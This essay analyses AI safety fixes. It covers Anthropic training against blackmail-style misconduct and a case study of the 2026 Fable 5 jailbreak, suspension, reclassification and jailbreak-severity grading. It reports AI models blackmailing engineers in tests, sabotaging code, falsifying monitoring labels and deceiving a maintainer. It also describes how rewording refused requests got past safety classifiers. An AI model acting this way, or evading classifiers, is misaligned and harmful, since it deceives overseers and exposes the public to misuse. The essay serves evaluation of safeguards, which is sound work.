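A very different set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The AI itself was not tempted to misbehave. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where a model rewrote each answer to better fit the principles, misconduct on the tests rose to 19%.

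The two methods differed more on a broader automated audit that neither set of training examples imitated. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while training on the advice examples produced the best overall result. The same thing happened with a released Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on the imitation dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

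A customer who saw only the blackmail score might have thought Sonnet 4.5 was almost as safe as Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They still think it is sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak.

Teaching principles also worked without conversations to imitate. The researchers trained models on documents about the principles and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably, few of which resembled the tests, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the gains lasted through further training aimed at preventing harm. The models in most of these experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have remembered it, though they might still have noticed it looked artificial.

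This is the best evidence in this area that a fix can prevent failures other than the one that prompted it. It counts against Yudkowsky's second premise, because the training seems to have changed what the models favoured. But Anthropic was testing its own methods, mostly on its smaller models, and says it can't rule out harmful behaviour that its tests miss.

A fix that works in new situations may still work only on failures with the same cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI agents developed the fixes, points out that one kind of misbehaviour can have several causes and that a fix for one may not work for another. It therefore tested each fix on fresh situations with the same cause. As with attack families, passing such a test is weak evidence about misbehaviour with other causes. Anthropic adds that the study did not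 check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

New kinds of misconduct have continued to appear. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. By May Anthropic had applied its broader training methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, and it released Mythos 5 in June. If Mythos 5 had the same training, the principles it was taught did not keep it from deceiving a software maintainer, though they had stopped earlier models from blackmailing engineers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest its training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would explain why it could say the attack was wrong and still continue with it.

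## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026: a model released after a fix

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. In its launch post, Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". Three days later the US government, worried about a jailbreak, issued an order that led Anthropic to take both models offline. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier aimed at that jailbreak.

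### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, searched its records for signs of misuse, and relied on safety classifiers separate from the model. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model so that an attacker who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only harmless requests, not dangerous ones. Honest users noticed the refusals on launch day, when people in the security industry joked that Fable 5 wouldn't do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique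 threat*.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who found that rewording a refused request got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work on software. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

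Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

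On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, in which it said, without elaborating, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

### What the fix added

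Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That is good evidence for Effect, the premise that the fix stops the known attack. It supports a wider claim only if the cases included rewordings that the engineers had never seen, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether they did.

If 1% of attempts still succeed, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. Anthropic adds that in the few cases where the model still answers, the information isn't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack.

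However, blocking a request may not stop an attacker from getting the same results. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those tests are right, anyone could get the results in Amazon's report from other models before the fix, and still can.

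The fix would matter more if the same rewording could have gotten Fable 5 to do work that weaker models can't. Nobody has publicly shown that it could, but Amazon's experiment was a poor way to find out. Amazon's researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, according to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report. Anthropic's comparison has the same limit if it covered only the tasks in that report. A better experiment would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and check whether the rewording gets Fable 5 to find them.

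*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose programmers send ten million harmless requests a day and the new classifier blocks an extra 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If attackers try the Amazon technique 100 times a day and the classifier stops 99 attempts, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stops. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests, including those from attackers.

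Anthropic also cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful evidence about Fable 5's safeguards because the testers worked for the government, not Anthropic. But it doesn't show that the fix improved them, because the old safeguards, which were in place when the department issued its directive, earned the same description.

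The fix blocked one route to work that was available elsewhere, and it probably made it easier for the government to back down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified lifting the export controls by citing a review of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that his letter also listed things Anthropic had agreed to do, such as detecting and addressing security problems proactively.

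Anthropic's promises may do more than the classifier to stop the next attack. The company said it would give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and let them test each new safeguard it built in response. Testers with early access could find weaknesses that a fix had missed, though the promises are not evidence that Fable 5 is safe.

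### What the testing before launch supports

The best evidence about other attacks came from testing before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. CyberScoop gives the figure as 1,000 hours. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak.

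Because the red teams could adapt, this is good evidence that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. In its earlier tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a public challenge produced a universal jailbreak after a long bounty programme had produced none.

Users of a popular model also soon spend more time trying to break it than any test can. Suppose 200 million people can use Fable 5 and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to break it. That is 20,000 hours, ten times as long as a 2,000-hour test. Most of these people would be much less skilled than the testers, but they would try different things.

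Amazon's finding was consistent with the test results, since a narrow jailbreak can exist without a universal one. But it showed that one team could find a gap within about two days of launch. The fix also came after the thousands of hours of testing, so that testing covered a slightly different system. This matters less here than when a developer retrains a model, because a classifier that only adds blocks shouldn't let old attacks through. But if the new classifier replaced an old one, someone needed to check that it still caught everything the old one had.

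The results also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. In launch week, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of its answers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic said that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. Because the claim is disputed, the screenshots are weak evidence about Fable 5. But such a narrow definition also makes it easier for a developer to report that nobody has found a jailbreak.

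### Was the government right to act?

Officials were reasonably worried because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only the safeguards kept the public from hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past those safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that other models did not pose a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

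A minor breach can also be a sign of a serious one. If a classifier blocks a request but allows a reworded version that gets the same result, it may be reacting to the wording more than to the user's intent. It could then make the same mistake with a more dangerous request. Officials who learned of the problem on Thursday could not have determined by Friday afternoon whether it would, and some may have thought it safer to take the model down first.

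Officials seem to have asked for something no developer could provide. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan say that they wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but the UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. A standard that every model fails can't identify the dangerous ones. Fable 5 still didn't meet that standard after the fix, but the government let it return.

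Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Dozens of security experts agreed in an open letter that named several such models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the claim had less support than the number of signatures suggests. Anthropic had read the report and run comparisons, but it had a great deal of money at stake. Its comparisons show that Amazon's results added little danger, but they don't rule out that a more determined attacker would have got further.

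The company was more convincing when it said, as it had at launch, that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. But that claim is in tension with "safe for general use". If someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, "safe" can mean at most that such jailbreaks will be rare and hard to find, and that the developer will notice and close them before they do much harm. Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so that it could investigate jailbreaks, fits this weaker meaning.

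Moussouris, the expert who read Amazon's report, founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She told The Atlantic in June that Anthropic had asked for her opinion but did not pay her. She described Fable 5's behaviour as "the model working as intended" in a passage of that article reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Her post for Luta Security, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, who need AI to repair code and test the repairs.

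She was at least half right. Anthropic did block the technique, but harmless coding requests suffered, as she had predicted. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers were and weren't supposed to block. The list classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as "benign use" and describes any blocks on such work as likely false positives. The new classifier therefore has to block a technique that closely resembles work Anthropic wants to allow.

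Moussouris's argument has a gap, because a repair reveals where the flaw was, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a patch. The same request can come from a programmer protecting her own product or from a thief studying someone else's. The conversation alone doesn't show which, just as it doesn't show whether users own the system they are attacking when they say they do. Anthropic plans to keep blocking everyone from the riskiest kinds of security work until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

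Politics may also have played a part. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some limits on AI exports, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the decision. If some officials already wanted the controls, repairing the classifier could not have resolved all of their objections.

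### From July to December

Anthropic relaxed one of Fable 5's restrictions in its successor, Fable 5.1. The new model's system card says Anthropic designed its safeguards to block the same risky exchanges but would allow some searching for software flaws. Finding flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Blocking this ability in June and allowing it a few months later could still make sense, because one more model that can find flaws adds less danger as more companies' models can find the same ones.

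In September Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time the institute had been left out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute was one of the groups whose testing had supported the claims about Fable 5, but that testing is much weaker evidence about a successor it hasn't seen.

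On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In July Anthropic had put a model back on sale after fixing one jailbreak. The new condition concerns the filters as a whole, which better suits the risk of unknown attacks. The assurance this pause provides will depend on how Anthropic measures improvement. If it counts only the known jailbreaks that the filters block, it could end the pause without learning much about whether they would block new ones.

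### Grading jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak receives a score on each of four axes:

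- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

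Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today gives them no gain, because every security scanner already detects it.

By that rule, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are right. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have focused it on whether the technique could get anything from the model that other models couldn't provide, which testers could investigate.

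Jailbreak severity is measured against existing tools, so if another company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, every jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in Fable 5 drops to CJS-0. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing any of these would no longer deprive attackers of much. But it also means that the reported severity of Fable 5's jailbreaks would fall even though the public was in more danger.

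Adding up the scores on each axis can also hide important differences. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that gives experts major new abilities across many kinds of attack, but takes months of skilled work to use, might score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A well-known trick that gives novices a little help might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The trick will probably cause more incidents, but a hostile government could put in the months of work that the secret jailbreak requires. Assessors would need to use their power to raise the secret jailbreak's level.

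The scale also covers only attacks that someone has found and reported. If every jailbreak reported in a year was CJS-0 or CJS-1, the safeguards might be strong, or people might have found worse jailbreaks and kept them to themselves. An official would need to know how hard skilled people had searched before drawing either conclusion.

### Who gets to see a jailbreak

Very few people could check the claims about Fable 5. Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and the government gave Anthropic no details of the threat in its directive. Almost everyone else had to rely on summaries from Anthropic, unnamed officials and Moussouris. Warner called for such decisions to follow a transparent process with clear rules.

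By convention, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes the details. This works because the patch removes the flaw. A jailbreak may have no complete fix and may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it can give attackers a method that still works.

Rescorla's question about software flaws, how likely attackers were to find them anyway, also helps in deciding what to disclose about a jailbreak. Attackers would probably think of a simple rewording within days, so hiding it gains little once the developer has responded. If a universal jailbreak took specialists months to build, the developer has good reason to keep the method secret. It could still publish when it received the report, how severe the jailbreak was, how long the fix took and whether outsiders had tested the fix.

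Anthropic now invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, but Anthropic both receives and judges the reports. After the events of June, a researcher who wants a small problem fixed might not report it for fear that millions of people would lose access to the product. A rival company might report a jailbreak to the US government in the hope of causing that loss.

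### What officials and auditors could ask for

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming verges on theatre when companies present it as a cure for every risk. They looked at how the industry used the term and found little agreement about what red-teaming was for, who should do it, what they should test, or what should happen to the results. A company could therefore truthfully say it had red-teamed a model while revealing little about the testing. The researchers proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after each exercise, including which version of the system the testers had and who would be responsible for fixing what they found.

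The same approach would have helped with the claims about Fable 5:

| Claim | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time | How many attempts did this include, and how many used wording the engineers hadn't seen? |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak | Who were they, how long did each spend, and how many deliberately planted weaknesses did they find? |
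| Weaker models could do the same work | Did anyone try the technique on tasks that weaker models fail? |
| Government testers called the safeguards extraordinarily strong | What result would have led them to say otherwise, and did the new version do better than the old on other attacks? |
| The classifier flags more harmless requests | How many more, and in what kinds of work? |

A company could answer most of these questions without revealing how any jailbreak works. If an answer would help attackers, the company could give the details to the auditor in confidence and publish the auditor's conclusion.

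Auditors will soon be able to put such questions to American developers. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

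The companies are therefore due to choose and hire their own auditors a month before the standards exist. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply and can face penalties for approving false accounts. If the standards define internal controls as only recording each jailbreak, fixing it and testing the fix, an auditor could approve every step of Anthropic's response in June without checking whether a different jailbreak would work.
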